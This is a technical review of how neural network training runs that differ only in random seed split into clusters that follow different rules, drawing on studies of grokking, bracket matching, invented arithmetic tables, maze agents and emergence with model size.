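Transformers, the type of network behind most current language models, at first seemed to learn only the linear rule. In *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers*, Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2023) argued that earlier researchers, who reported OOD accuracy below 20%, had stopped training too soon, when ID accuracy levelled off. With much longer training, mean OOD accuracy across ten seeds reached about 80%, and several runs became almost perfect.

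Murty and colleagues call this delayed improvement structural grokking. In ordinary grokking, a network that has memorised its training examples suddenly starts to succeed on new ones, long after its training accuracy has peaked. In structural grokking, a network that already succeeds on new examples like those in training changes the rule it applies to unfamiliar kinds.

Their results make it hard to tell what individual runs did. Their training curves show the average of ten seeds, so a slow rise could mean that every run improved slowly, or that runs switched suddenly at different times. They also counted a seed as successful if its OOD accuracy eventually crossed 80%, so a run that crossed 80% and then fell back could count as a success.

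Qin and colleagues plotted the runs separately. On the original question data, training loss and ID accuracy followed almost the same course in every run. Just after the training loss levelled off, every run scored 0% on the diagnostic set, so all of them seem to have adopted the linear rule first. Accuracy on that set then began to rise, but the runs diverged, and in many of them it swung widely. Some were still swinging late in training, even though the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight adjustment, was steadily falling.

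One possible reason for the swings is that a single network can contain both rules. In *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees*, Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2024) looked for both rules by pruning, switching off some attention heads and leaving the other weights unchanged. Their network had trained for 15,000 steps and scored 30% on the diagnostic set. One pruned version scored 100% on that set, while another, which kept a different selection of heads, scored 0% on it and still scored 100% on the ID test.

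When they repeated this at checkpoints throughout training, they first found a linear subnetwork at about 6,000 steps. A hierarchical subnetwork appeared at about 9,000 steps, when the full network still scored only 5%. Both were present for most of the rest of training, even as the full network came closer to following the hierarchical rule.

Pruning could create a rule instead of finding one already in the network, since the search for the hierarchical subnetwork used 100 diagnostic sentences. Ahuja and colleagues checked for this by running the same searches on untrained networks, and the searches failed. In another experiment, they supplemented the 100,000 training examples with 10,000 that fit only the hierarchical rule. They could then no longer find a linear subnetwork, and the full network soon reached perfect OOD accuracy without the usual noise.

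This is good evidence that ambiguous training data leads a network to develop both rules, but it doesn't show that each swing in accuracy comes from a shift in the balance between them. The account is also incomplete, because networks with only one attention head per layer averaged about 70% on the diagnostic set even though pruning generally found neither subnetwork. It may not apply to the text classifiers either, since Bhaskar and colleagues found no pair of competing solutions in their fine-tuned BERT.

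### Which sentences favour which rule

Qin and colleagues found that a model's choice of rule for forming questions depends heavily on the statements it only copies, especially on whether they are centre-embedded or right-branching.

A centre-embedded sentence has one clause in the middle of another, as in "The keys that unlock the cabinet are on the table". The relative clause separates "are" from its subject, "keys", and puts a different noun, "cabinet", next to the verb. A right-branching sentence adds its extra clauses at the end, as in "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait", so the main verb stays close to its subject.

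The models learn by predicting each next word, including the words of the statement they are about to copy. The previous word is often enough to predict the right verb form in a right-branching sentence but not in a centre-embedded one, where the model does better if it tracks which subject goes with which verb. Qin and colleagues argue that centre-embedded sentences therefore push the model towards representing sentence structure, which it then uses when forming questions.

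To test this, they kept all the training questions and changed only the copied statements. With no copied statements, or only right-branching ones, the models scored no higher than 75% on the diagnostic set. When all the copied statements were centre-embedded, the models strongly preferred the hierarchical rule. Every model scored 100% on the ID test, so that test did not reveal these differences.

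They then mixed the two types in different proportions, always with 50,000 questions and 50,000 copied statements. Making just 1% of the statements right-branching made models noticeably less likely to learn the hierarchical rule. When 99% were right-branching, the models consistently scored 0%, which means they had learned the linear rule.

For tense inflection, centre-embedded sentences can be part of the task itself if the two nouns are both singular or both plural. The researchers varied the share of these sentences without changing the size of the training set. They used two diagnostic sets, one with centre-embedded sentences and one with sentences like "The keys to the cabinet are on the table".

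The models followed the hierarchical rule on the centre-embedded set whatever the training mix, but followed it on the other set only if they had trained on enough centre-embedded sentences. A model can therefore use the rule when a relative clause follows the subject but not when a phrase like "to the cabinet" does. Pooling the two sets could give such a model a steady intermediate score even if it treated each kind of sentence consistently.

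The type of relative clause also made some difference. In "the keys that unlock the cabinet", the keys are the subject of "unlock", while in "the keys that the bear uses", they are the object of "uses". With 30 seeds for each mixture, both types worked about equally well for question formation. For tense inflection, subject clauses had the stronger effect, although models trained mostly on object clauses still leaned towards the hierarchical rule.

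### Measuring the swings

Qin and colleagues used the same 50 seeds in their main experiments. The question models had six layers, the tense models had four, and the vocabulary contained 72 items. Each run lasted 300,000 steps, which is 24 passes through the training data with the settings that Ahuja and colleagues used.

The researchers saved a checkpoint every 2,000 steps, which gives 150 checkpoints per run, and calculated total variation as

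TV = (1/N) Σ |Acc(i) − Acc(i − 1)|,

where Acc(i) is the accuracy on the diagnostic set at checkpoint i, written as a fraction between 0 and 1, and N is the number of checkpoints. The vertical bars mean that rises and falls both count as positive, so they can't cancel out.

A gradual climb from 0% to 100% has the same TV as a single switch, 1/150 (about 0.0067), as long as accuracy never falls. If accuracy alternates between 30% and 70%, it changes by 0.4 at every step, so the TV is 0.4. The table compares these with other imaginary runs.

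| Accuracy during training | TV |
|---|---|
| stays at 0% | 0 |
| switches once from 0% to 100% | 0.0067 |
| switches from 0% to 100%, back to 0%, then to 100% again | 0.02 |
| alternates between 97% and 100% throughout | 0.03 |
| switches from 0% to 100%, then alternates between 60% and 100% for the last ten checkpoints | 0.033 |
| alternates between 30% and 70% for the first half, then stays at 70% | 0.2 |
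| alternates between 30% and 70% throughout | 0.4 |

TV detects constant, large fluctuations well, but it is less good at showing whether a run has settled by the end. The run that stays at 70% for the whole second half of training has a TV six times as high as the run that becomes unstable in its last ten checkpoints. TV is also lower for a run that changes rule three times than for one that always follows the hierarchical rule but makes slightly more errors at every second checkpoint.

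These problems arise because TV averages over all of training. To find out which runs had settled, a researcher could calculate TV over only the last third, for example.

### The horseshoe

To see how stability relates to the rule a run learns, Qin and colleagues plotted each run's TV against its final accuracy on the diagnostic set for five mixtures of centre-embedded and right-branching statements. TV was low among runs that ended near 0% or 100% and higher among runs that ended in between.

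All the stable runs ended at either 0% or 100%, regardless of the training mixture. The mixture affected how many runs were stable and which of the two values they reached. When nearly all the copied statements were of one type, more runs were stable, and most of those followed the same rule. When 10% were right-branching, the stable runs split between 0% and 100%. This bimodal pattern appeared among runs that had the same training data and differed only in their seeds.

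The tense inflection results formed a similar horseshoe. The researchers plotted only diagnostic sentences like "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", because the models applied the hierarchical rule to centre-embedded sentences whatever the mixture.

Part of the horseshoe is unavoidable, because a run that commits early and stays close to 100% has no room for large swings and must have a low TV. A run could also have a TV of almost zero by staying at 50% throughout, so the gap in the plot where such runs would be is more informative. It suggests that with these training sets, runs didn't settle on a mixture of the two rules.

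The stable runs at 0% are harder to interpret because, on the original question data, every run scored 0% before its accuracy started to rise. A run still at 0% after 300,000 steps may have settled permanently on the linear rule or may not have started to switch yet. TV is low in both cases, and only longer training could distinguish them. The first explanation is more convincing when 99% of the copied statements are right-branching, since the runs then all follow the linear rule. It is less convincing for mixtures in which other runs reached 100%.

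Qin and colleagues conclude that OOD accuracy is clearly bimodal only when they exclude the unstable runs. They suggest that future studies of variation between runs should consider training stability, because this may show that other behaviours are bimodal too. Their recommendation is about how to analyse runs and leaves open whether unstable runs should count in the reported results.

The paper doesn't give a TV value above which a run counts as unstable. This makes the claim hard to check precisely, because the cut-off determines how many runs are excluded. Intermediate scores also tend to go with high TV, so a stricter cut-off will generally remove more of them and make the distribution look more bimodal. Anyone repeating the analysis would do well to choose the cut-off before looking at the final scores, or to show the distribution at several cut-offs.

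OOD accuracy can also have two peaks when no runs are excluded. In one of Ahuja and colleagues' settings, which used a different training objective and a deeper network, mean OOD accuracy was 60% and three of the five runs were perfect, so the other two must have scored close to 0%. Five runs are too few to establish a pattern, but Zhao and colleagues also found two peaks when they trained question-formation models for twice as many steps, and they don't mention excluding any runs.

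The explanation for the unstable runs is less certain than the horseshoe pattern. Qin and colleagues propose that competition between the two rules makes accuracy swing. Their evidence is that mixed training data produces more unstable runs than data dominated by one type of sentence. They also suggest that structural grokking depends on this competition, because models whose training data clearly favours one rule learn it straight away. However, they didn't look for the competing rules inside their own models, and they say only that the instability could be the same phenomenon that Ahuja and colleagues describe.

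They also present their experiments as case studies, using sentences generated from a simplified grammar. Murty and colleagues acknowledge similar limits. All their data came from artificial grammars, their language tasks covered only English, and they did not study how the size of the training set affects the delayed switch. These limits don't undermine the results for these models, but they are a reason not to assume that larger models trained on ordinary text would show the same horseshoe.

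### Steady runs that follow neither rule

The finding that stable runs end at 0% or 100% has an important exception. In the published version of their paper, Qin and colleagues report that models can become stable by memorising sentence structures instead of committing to a rule, if their training data contains few structures. In the abstract of a 2024 workshop version, they had written that models stabilise only when they commit to a rule.

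The researchers measured data variety by counting distinct syntax trees, which are diagrams of how the words in a sentence group together. "My unicorn entertains her tyrannosaurus" and "Your zebra eats some apples" share no words but have the same tree. Each training set had 50,000 questions and 50,000 centre-embedded statements to copy. The copied statements all favoured the hierarchical rule, and only the number of distinct trees among them changed between training sets.

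For each training set, the researchers calculated a commitment ratio, the share of the 50 runs whose final accuracy was above 95% or below 5%. If final accuracies were spread evenly from 0% to 100%, the ratio would be about 10%. They reported the ratio alongside TV because it uses only final accuracy, so it can count a run as committed when its accuracy swings during training but happens to end at 97%.

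When the copied statements had very few distinct trees, training was fairly stable but the models did not consistently follow a rule. With a moderate number of trees, training was least stable, and relatively few runs learned to apply the hierarchical rule to every kind of sentence. With many trees, training was most stable and the models consistently followed the hierarchical rule. The instability at moderate variety arose even though the copied statements all favoured one rule. Qin and colleagues explain it as a competition between memorising structures and learning a general rule, similar to the competition between the two grammar rules.

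To check that the stable runs with few syntax trees had memorised structures, the researchers compared each diagnostic sentence with the training data by tree-edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one tree into another. When the copied statements all had the same tree, accuracy fell as the distance increased, reaching chance level for the least similar sentences, but when they had five different trees, accuracy did not depend on distance.

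Excluding unstable runs would not produce two clean peaks here. The memorising runs have low TV, so they would pass the filter, and their overall scores would depend on how many diagnostic sentences resemble the structures seen in training. A score of 60% could come from a model that is reliable on familiar structures and performs at chance on the rest. A researcher would need to break the score down by sentence structure to recognise such a run.

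Variety also explains an odd result with right-branching statements. When every copied statement was right-branching, the models scored about 25%, so they followed neither rule. When 1% were centre-embedded, the models consistently followed the linear rule, even though centre-embedded sentences favour the hierarchical rule when they are common. Qin and colleagues attribute the result to the lack of variety among right-branching sentences, in which the main auxiliary always follows the subject noun. They tested this by keeping the centre-embedded share at 1% and changing only the number of distinct trees within it. Again, the models committed to a rule only when the sentences were varied enough.

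## Which other tasks produce clusters of runs?

Runs also form clusters on tasks unrelated to grammar, including judging strings of brackets and completing tables of invented arithmetic. In several of these experiments, many runs follow none of the expected rules. Image classifiers show no clusters on ordinary tests, but those tests couldn't reveal whether the runs had learned different rules.

### Three clusters of bracket networks

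Li and colleagues trained 270 transformers that could label every ID string correctly either by counting brackets or by checking that they nest. The networks had one, two or three layers, two or four attention heads per layer, and one of three levels of weight decay, including none. Weight decay pulls every weight slightly towards zero throughout training. For each of the 18 combinations of settings, the researchers trained 15 networks, pairing each of five seeds for the initial weights with each of three for the order of the data. All 270 networks reached at least 99% accuracy on ID strings.

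Scores on the diagnostic set of 1,000 strings had a peak near 0% and a smaller one near 90%. A score of 100% means the network followed the nesting rule on every string. Sixty-six networks scored exactly 0% and 28 scored at least 90%, but only three of those 28 got every string right.

The researchers also compared the networks' answers string by string using t-SNE, which places networks with similar answers close together on a map. The map showed a counting cluster, a nesting cluster and a small third cluster of 18 networks that judged strings by their first symbol. Li and colleagues take this as support for the view that rule-following is "a categorical phenomenon, not a continuum".

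The scores divide less cleanly than the map suggests. About 90 networks scored below 10%, 28 scored at least 90% and 18 used the first symbol, but roughly half of the 270 fit none of these groups. t-SNE can also make groups look more separate than they are. By the researchers' criterion, only 53% of the networks reached a score of at most 20% or at least 80% and stayed in that range for nearly all the rest of training.

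The 270 networks differ in settings as well as seeds, so pooling them can create two peaks that no single setting would produce. For example, all the one-layer networks with weight decay learned to count, and all the two-layer networks with the strongest weight decay learned nesting. Together they would look bimodal, even though retraining with the same setting would give the same rule every time.

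Among networks with the same settings, changing only the initial weights or only the order of the data often moved OOD accuracy by ten points or more, and in the most extreme case by over 90. The clearest split is among the 30 one-layer networks without weight decay, of which 12 counted brackets and 18 used the first symbol. Half of the 30 had two attention heads and half had four, but the number of heads made no significant difference to OOD accuracy at any depth. Seeds alone therefore seem to have produced the two clusters, and no network in either had learned to check nesting.

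### A leftover heuristic

A network that used only the first symbol would score 75% on the ID test. It would classify all the properly nested strings correctly, since they always begin with an opening bracket, but only half of the others. The 18 networks in the third cluster scored at least 99%, so they must use another method on familiar strings and the first-symbol heuristic only on unfamiliar ones.

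Li and colleagues suggest that the heuristic comes from a vestigial circuit, a part of the network that was useful early in training but is no longer needed. The first symbol is a helpful clue before the network has learned anything better. Later, the network learns to override this clue on the kinds of strings it trains on. Training never includes strings with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but incorrect nesting, so it doesn't teach the network to override the clue on those strings.

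The first-symbol cluster contains 18 of the 30 one-layer networks trained without weight decay and none of the 60 trained with it. This fits the expectation that weight decay gradually erases a circuit that no longer helps. Many one-layer networks that ended up counting also seem to have gone through a first-symbol phase, scoring about 55% on the diagnostic set. The researchers could check individual answers only at five saved checkpoints, but the one-layer networks that scored between 54% and 56% at those checkpoints almost always judged by the first symbol.

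This is good evidence that weight decay prevents the behaviour, but weaker evidence for the leftover circuit, which the researchers did not locate inside the networks. Two- and three-layer networks also scored near 55% at some point in training, but they weren't using the first symbol at the checkpoints examined, so a matching score is not enough to identify the rule a network is using.

### Depth and weight decay

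One-layer networks never learned nesting. Two-layer networks tended most strongly towards nesting, and only 2% of them scored below 20%. Scores for three-layer networks varied widely, and the largest group, 20 out of 90, scored below 10%.

Weight decay made behaviour more consistent across runs, but it pushed one- and three-layer networks towards counting and two-layer networks towards nesting. This makes it hard to argue that one rule is easier for all networks.

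The type of network matters too. Li and colleagues also trained LSTMs, a kind of recurrent network, and every one that learned the task scored above 60% on the diagnostic set, so none of them had learned to count. *Twin Studies of Factors in OOD Generalization*, an earlier workshop paper on a similar choice between counting and nesting, reports that LSTMs consistently learn the hierarchical rule, while the rule transformers learn varies with both settings and seed.

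### Predicting the rule from familiar data

If runs in different clusters work differently internally, researchers might be able to tell them apart without a diagnostic set. Li and colleagues tested this by looking at where each attention head attends after the network has read the whole string, just before it answers.

They called a position a violation if the string up to and including it had more closing brackets than opening ones. In `()))`, the third and fourth symbols are violations. They called a head hierarchical if it gave every violation more attention than every other position, or the reverse, on at least 80% of the ID strings that contained both kinds of position.

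Of the two- and three-layer networks with a hierarchical head, 96% leaned towards nesting, meaning that they scored above 50% on the diagnostic set. But only 68% of the networks that leaned towards nesting had such a head, so the method missed many of them.

The researchers then tried to predict the behaviour of held-out networks. They scored each method by the chance that it ranks a random nesting network above a random network of another kind, so guessing would score 0.5. The presence of a hierarchical head scored 0.85, while depth, width and weight decay alone scored 0.95. When the held-out networks had a combination of depth and weight decay absent from the predictor's training data, the settings scored 0.54, barely better than guessing, and the heads scored 0.73. So the settings account for much of the clustering among the 270 networks, but the attention patterns contain some additional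 information.

The heads can predict whether a network follows the nesting rule without helping it do so. When the researchers forced all the heads to spread their attention evenly, networks with one type of hierarchical head followed the rule less, as expected. Networks with the other type followed it more, so that type had been hindering them. ID accuracy fell by only 0.6% on average, so the same experiment on ID data alone would have suggested that the attention patterns hardly mattered.

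Li and colleagues also studied 79 language models trained to form questions with Qin and colleagues' procedure. These models are a better test of the seed's effect because they share one configuration and differ essentially only in their initial weights and data order. All 79 had perfect ID accuracy, and their OOD answers, when mapped, again formed a linear cluster and a hierarchical one.

Here the researchers looked for a head that attends to the main auxiliary just before the model writes the question. They found at least one in 59 of the models. The precision and recall they report imply that 45 of those 59 (76%) leaned towards the hierarchical rule, compared with 8 of the other 20 (40%). The presence of such a head is therefore a useful clue to a model's cluster, but far from a reliable test. Disabling these heads barely changed OOD behaviour.

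### Two tables that partly agree

Another experiment shows how rare the expected rules can be. It used operations that, like addition, combine two items to give a third. Every result of such an operation can be listed in a table. The researchers chose pairs of tables that covered the same items and agreed in at least half of their cells. They trained small networks only on the cells where the tables agreed, so the training data fit both tables. They then used the remaining cells to test which table, if either, a network had learned.

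In the largest version, the researchers trained 10,000 networks on a pair of tables with 24 items. About 6.5% learned one table, thirteen times as many as the 0.5% that learned the other. The remaining 93% got all the training cells right but completed neither table.

The other 93% may have done more than memorise their training cells. With another pair of tables, networks trained on a random 60% of the cells where the tables agreed always got the other 40% right. They had learned something general about the overlap, even when they didn't extend it to either full table.

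An ambiguous training set can lead to two solutions, one or none, depending on the pair of tables. For a pair with 120 items, about 4 of 100 networks learned one table and about 6 learned the other. With a third pair, networks only ever learned the table in which the order of the two items doesn't matter. With a fourth, no network learned either table, possibly because some answers were much more common in the training cells than in the full tables.

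To measure stability, the researchers counted how many of a network's answers changed from one training step to the next during the last 500 of 3,000 steps. This count can detect changes that Qin and colleagues' TV would miss, because TV tracks accuracy, and a network can change many answers while its accuracy stays the same.

Networks that learned either table completely stopped changing their answers. Many of the others kept changing their answers until late in training, even though their answers on the training cells were fixed. The learning rate stayed constant throughout, and the researchers think these late changes would probably have been less apparent if it had fallen towards the end. But many other networks followed neither table and didn't change at all. The researchers speculate that some of these had found other simple solutions that nobody has identified. Removing the networks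 that were still changing would therefore not leave only the two expected groups.

### When is the outcome fixed?

Every training step in this experiment used all the training cells, so data order could not vary, and the initial weights determined the result. To find out when a small disturbance no longer changes the outcome, the researchers added a little random noise to a network's weights at evenly spaced points during training, then continued training from each altered copy.

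The outcome was not robust to noise at the start of training, but it became robust well before the network's answers on the remaining cells showed which table it would learn. Around step 600, one network briefly moved towards the wrong table and became more sensitive to noise at about the same time, then returned to the table it eventually learned. The early gain in robustness resembles Kwok and colleagues' finding that small changes to an image classifier's weights soon lose most of their effect. Here, however, the tables also show which solution each disturbed copy reached.

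A network can still lose a solution it has learned if the training data changes. The researchers first trained networks on a random sample of one full table, so that they reliably learned it, and then continued training on only the cells where two tables agreed. About 7% of the networks partly lost the table they had learned while still getting every training cell right, and a few later recovered it. With the two tables swapped, the figure was 8%. So the locking-in seen earlier seems to depend partly on how a network reached its solution, not only on which solution it reached.

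### Colour, shape and maze agents

Runs can also differ in which goal the agent learns. In reinforcement learning, an agent is a program that learns by trial and error from rewards. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) trained agents to reach a yellow line in a small maze, then tested them in mazes that contained a yellow gem and a line of another colour. An agent that had learned to seek yellow things should go to the gem, and one that had learned to seek lines should go to the line.

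The researchers trained over 1,000 agents, including several sets of 100 that differed only in the seed. The seed determined both an agent's initial weights and its training mazes, so the training data varied within each set. The researchers then tested each agent on 1,000 new mazes. A typical trained agent reached an object in about 4 steps, compared with 96 for an agent that moved at random, so they could distinguish an unusual preference from a lack of skill.

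Agents sometimes stepped on one object by accident on the way to the other. When one object was invisible, agents still reached it first about 20% of the time. The researchers therefore treated choosing an object in 80% of mazes as a full preference, so a perfectly divided population would have peaks near 20% and 80%.

When the choice was between a red line and a yellow gem, most agents strongly preferred the gem, though several had no preference. When the line was green, many agents preferred the line and others still preferred the gem. Changing the line's colour appeared to make some agents choose by shape.

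The more likely explanation is how the agents detect colour. They receive each image as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue, and yellow appears in both the red and the green grid. An agent that learned to find the yellow line in the green grid can also detect a green line there, while one that relied on the red grid will go for the yellow gem. Either grid works in training, so which one an agent learns to use is arbitrary.

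To test this, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 new agents on plain black backgrounds and made them choose between a red line and a green line. The agents split roughly evenly, but many had no strong preference, which suggests that they used both grids. An agent's choice between the two lines explained 56% of the variation in how often it chose the yellow gem over a red line. These results support the colour explanation for much of the difference between agents, and suggest more a range of preferences than two clean clusters.

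Another result does not fit the explanation. The researchers trained 100 agents to reach a red line on a black background. The line is visible only in the red grid, so the researchers expected all the agents to behave alike. But when the agents had to choose between a yellow line and a red gem, they again split roughly evenly, and the researchers say they don't know why.

They also found behaviour too rare to count as a cluster. Of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, one was highly capable and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. If one run in 512 behaves this way, a set of 100 runs has about an 18% chance of including an example.

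### Gaps that rest on a few runs

Some reports of clusters are based on very few runs. In *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations*, Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues (2023) trained vision networks to decide whether two objects in a picture were identical. They started with networks already trained to match images with captions, fine-tuned each one on one of four kinds of object (squiggles, handwritten characters, coloured shapes or photographs of real things), and tested it on the other three.

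A vision transformer fine-tuned on squiggles generalised best. Most of its five runs scored nearly 100% on the other objects, but one did much worse on all three OOD tests. The next best was a convolutional network fine-tuned on handwritten characters. Two of its five runs did much worse than the other three, which scored above 80%. The researchers describe both distributions as bimodal.

All runs of each network type started with the same weights, so the order of the training images was the only planned source of randomness. This fits the evidence from fine-tuned BERTs that data order can affect how a network generalises. The networks had learned the task, with median in-distribution accuracies of 99.6% for the transformer and 97.4% for the convolutional network.

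But one poor run out of five could be an isolated outlier, and five points are too few to estimate the shape of a distribution. The gap appears on all three OOD tests, but those tests score the same five networks, so they aren't three independent confirmations. The researchers saw no consistent gap for the other kinds of training objects, but this is weak evidence that those networks are free of the problem, because if a fifth of runs generalised badly, a set of five would include no bad runs about a third of the time.

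*Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026) reports two peaks in the scores of an agent that operates a computer. On the hardest of three tasks, 40% of runs scored around 0.09 and 60% around 0.80. This result comes from only ten seeds, and a test for more than one peak gave a p-value of 0.07, which is not usually considered statistically significant. The choice of training examples accounted for 48% of the variation on that task, so the seed was not the only important source of variation.

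### Clusters of training paths

Runs can also differ in how they reach a solution. In *Delays, Detours, and Forks in the Road*, Hu, Chen and colleagues (2023) trained networks with 40 seeds per task and recorded 14 simple measurements of the weights throughout training, such as their average size and spread. They used a statistical model to sort the checkpoints into a few states and mapped the routes that runs took between those states.

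One task was modular addition, in which the network adds two numbers and gives the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. Some runs went directly from the starting state to a state in which they solved new problems, while others went through one or two extra states first and took thousands more passes through the data.

Hu and colleagues call a state a detour if some runs skip it and runs that spend longer in it tend to learn more slowly. For modular addition, the share of training that a run spent in each state explained about 98% of the variation in how long the run took to learn. A high figure is unsurprising, because a run that learns slowly is bound to spend longer in the early states. The researchers say they were describing completed runs, not forecasting.

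The standard image classifiers showed no forks. All 40 runs on CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 categories) followed the same route, as did all 40 on MNIST (handwritten digits). These results alone might suggest that forks occur in arithmetic but not in image recognition.

To check, the researchers changed the training setup and kept the tasks the same. From the CIFAR-100 network, they removed batch normalisation, which keeps the signals inside a network on a similar scale, and residual connections, which let signals skip layers. Both features make training smoother. Without them, the route forked near the start, and runs took about 3,500 steps to learn on average on the fast branch and about 7,300 on the slow one. For modular addition, the researchers did the opposite, adding a form of normalisation and using smaller batches of examples. The network learned about 30 times faster, and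 the forks disappeared.

The table's last column gives the average difference between two runs in how they divided their training time among the states.

| Task | Training setup | Routes | Average difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modular addition | original | forked | 0.496 |
| Modular addition | made smoother | single | 0.038 |
| Finding the 3 relevant bits out of 40 | original | forked | 0.183 |
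| CIFAR-100 | standard | single | 0.028 |
| CIFAR-100 | made less smooth | forked | 0.806 |
| MNIST | standard | single | 0.063 |

These clusters group runs by training history, and they don't show that runs on different routes learned different rules. Hu and colleagues did not use a diagnostic set, so they can't rule out that two runs took different routes to the same solution, or took the same route but would answer unfamiliar examples differently. The experiment does show that sensitivity to the seed can depend on the training setup, even on the same task.

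### Why standard image classifiers show one peak

The largest studies of seeds found a single peak in accuracy. Picard (2021), in *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. Five hundred longer runs scored between 90.14% and 91.41%, and 10,000 shorter ones scored between 89.01% and 90.83%, with each set clustered closely around one value.

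Jordan also used CIFAR-10 and removed the effect of luck with particular test images. He estimated a standard deviation between runs of 0.52 points after four passes through the data and only 0.033 points after full training, so longer training removed most of the real differences between runs.

The simplest explanation for the single peak is that these tests were in-distribution. The bracket networks all scored at least 99% on in-distribution strings, so they would also have shown one peak if Li and colleagues had tested them only on those. A single peak on CIFAR-10 therefore doesn't rule out groups of classifiers that rely on different features.

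Runs differ more when tested on unfamiliar images, but they still don't form clear groups. Jordan trained 1,000 classifiers on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, and estimated the real standard deviation between runs on several kinds of test image. It was 0.034 points on ordinary ImageNet photographs, 0.257 points on sketches of the same kinds of object, and about 0.18 points on two other collections of unusual images. Ginjala and colleagues found a similar contrast in speech recognition, which also held for a larger model. Its error rates over three seeds spanned 0.06 points on familiar recordings and 2.66 points on unfamiliar ones.

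Jordan found almost no relationship between how well an ImageNet classifier did on one unusual collection of images and how well it did on the others. The only notable link was between the two collections that contained many sketches, and it explained just 14% of the variation. The runs are therefore unlikely to fall into two broad types, one generally better at handling unfamiliar images, because a run that did well on one collection would then tend to do well on the others. They could still divide in a narrower way, such as by whether they rely on texture or outline.

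A set of sketches is OOD but not diagnostic, because sketches differ from photographs in many ways at once, and each difference may help a classifier on some images and hurt it on others. The maze experiments are closer to a diagnostic set. They make agents choose between two objects that each share something with the goal from training, and they revealed large differences between equally capable agents.

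The task probably matters too. Runs can split between two rules only if the training data is consistent with both. When Ahuja and colleagues added examples that fitted only the hierarchical grammar rule, their network soon learned that rule perfectly. But ambiguity is not enough, because most networks trained on the tables of invented arithmetic learned neither of the expected solutions.

The training setup affects how runs divide, as the effect of weight decay on the first-symbol cluster shows, and it can even produce large differences on ID tests. Jordan fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing. The estimated real standard deviation of accuracy was 0.21 points for the smaller model and 2.08 for the larger one, whose test accuracy could vary by more than 15 points. Earlier researchers had reported that fine-tuning the larger model was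 unstable.

The available studies can't fully separate these three explanations. Hu and colleagues changed the training setup but did not test which rules the networks had learned, while Picard and Jordan used standard image collections that were not designed to be ambiguous. A more direct test would be to train an ordinary image classifier with hundreds of seeds on pictures in which colour and shape predict the label equally well, then test it on pictures in which they conflict. Doing this with and without batch normalisation would show whether a smoother training setup also makes runs more likely to learn the same rule.

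## How do model size, training data and metric affect the clusters?

Larger models and more relevant training data usually raise the share of runs that reach the better cluster, rather than improving every run a little. The two clusters can appear suddenly at a particular model size, and in several tasks they remain when a continuous score replaces right-or-wrong scoring. Nearly all of this evidence comes from small models, because few researchers have trained large ones with enough seeds to show how the scores are distributed.

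The most detailed study is by Zhao and colleagues, who did hundreds of training runs at each of many model sizes. They wanted to explain emergence, in which an ability that smaller language models lack seems to appear suddenly in larger ones. Researchers usually look for emergence by training one model at each size. Zhao's team argues that the sudden jump can come from a gradual change in the probability that a run succeeds.

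### Sums and counts longer than those in training

Two of their tasks test length generalisation, the ability to handle longer examples than those in training. In the addition task, a transformer adds two numbers and writes the answer starting with the last digit. Labels mark the place of each digit, so the model receives 34 + 28 as `a0, 3, a1, 4, +, a0, 2, a1, 8` and should answer `a1, 2, a0, 6`, which is 62 in reverse. The training numbers had up to 35 digits and the test numbers had 40. In the counting task, the model receives two numbers, such as 5 and 9, and writes 5, 6, 7, 8, 9. The training sequences contained up to 30 numbers and the test sequences contained 60.

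An answer counts as correct only if every part of it is right. The researchers trained 200 models at each size for addition and 250 for counting. They varied the number of layers (depth) and the number of attention heads per layer (width) separately to see the effect of each.

The training data is ambiguous, because a method that fails on longer examples fits it as well as one that works at any length. But testing on longer examples is less informative than using a diagnostic set that distinguishes two known rules. A score near 0% shows that a model's method fails but doesn't identify the method, and different failing runs may have learned different methods.

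### Two peaks at a minimum size

The smallest addition models all failed on 40-digit numbers. When the researchers increased the width to two heads, or the depth to three layers, some runs did very well while others still scored close to 0%. The successful runs formed a second peak at the high end of the accuracy scale straight away, rather than gradually separating from the failing group.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that this point marks the minimum capacity needed to learn the task. To locate it, they used the Wasserstein distance to compare the scores at each size with those at the largest size. For two sets with the same number of runs, this means sorting each set by score, pairing runs of the same rank, and taking the root mean square of the score differences. If 90% of the largest models score 100% and the rest score 0%, a size at which every run fails is 95 points away, and a size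 at which half the runs succeed is 63 points away. For addition, this distance fell most sharply early, when the first successful runs appeared.

Beyond that size, success gradually became more likely. The most common score stayed near 0% as long as failures outnumbered successes and then jumped, while the mean rose much more smoothly. The researchers counted any run above 20% as a success. Both the share of successful runs and their average accuracy rose gradually, except between two and three layers.

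At the smallest model sizes that can learn to add long numbers, most training runs still fail. A researcher who trains only one model per size would probably see only failures at those sizes, and would therefore tend to overestimate the size required.

"Minimum capacity" may be too strong a term for the sizes at which no run was seen to succeed. If each run had a 1.5% chance of success, all 200 runs would fail about 5% of the time. All the addition models were also limited to 30,000 training steps, so a small model might be able to represent the solution but rarely find it in that time. The change between two and three layers also looks abrupt partly because there is no size in between to test.

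The counting task provides better evidence of a real limit. One-layer models failed on sequences of 60 at every width tested, though they were almost perfect on sequences of 30. Adding heads did not help, so the limit seems to depend on depth and not just on the number of weights. The one-layer bracket networks that never learned nesting may be another example.

### What one model per size can show

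Suppose the chance of success is 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% at four model sizes, and that successful runs score 100% and the others 0%. The mean score rises by 20 points at each step, but someone who trains one model per size sees only scores of 0% or 100%. There is a 54% chance that the scores start at 0%, jump once and stay at 100%, and the jump could come at any of the three steps. There is also a 39% chance that at least one model does worse than the next smaller one.

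Something similar happened in the counting task. To describe how sudden an improvement is, Zhao and colleagues used two existing measures, linearity (L) and breakthroughness (B). If I is the total improvement, and d stands for the changes between neighbouring sizes, then

L = I / √(mean of d²) and B = I / √(median of d²).

Scores of 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100 give a linearity of 4 and a breakthroughness of 4. Scores of 0, 2, 4, 98 and 100 give a linearity of 2.1 but a breakthroughness of 50, because breakthroughness uses the median difference between consecutive scores, which the one large jump doesn't affect.

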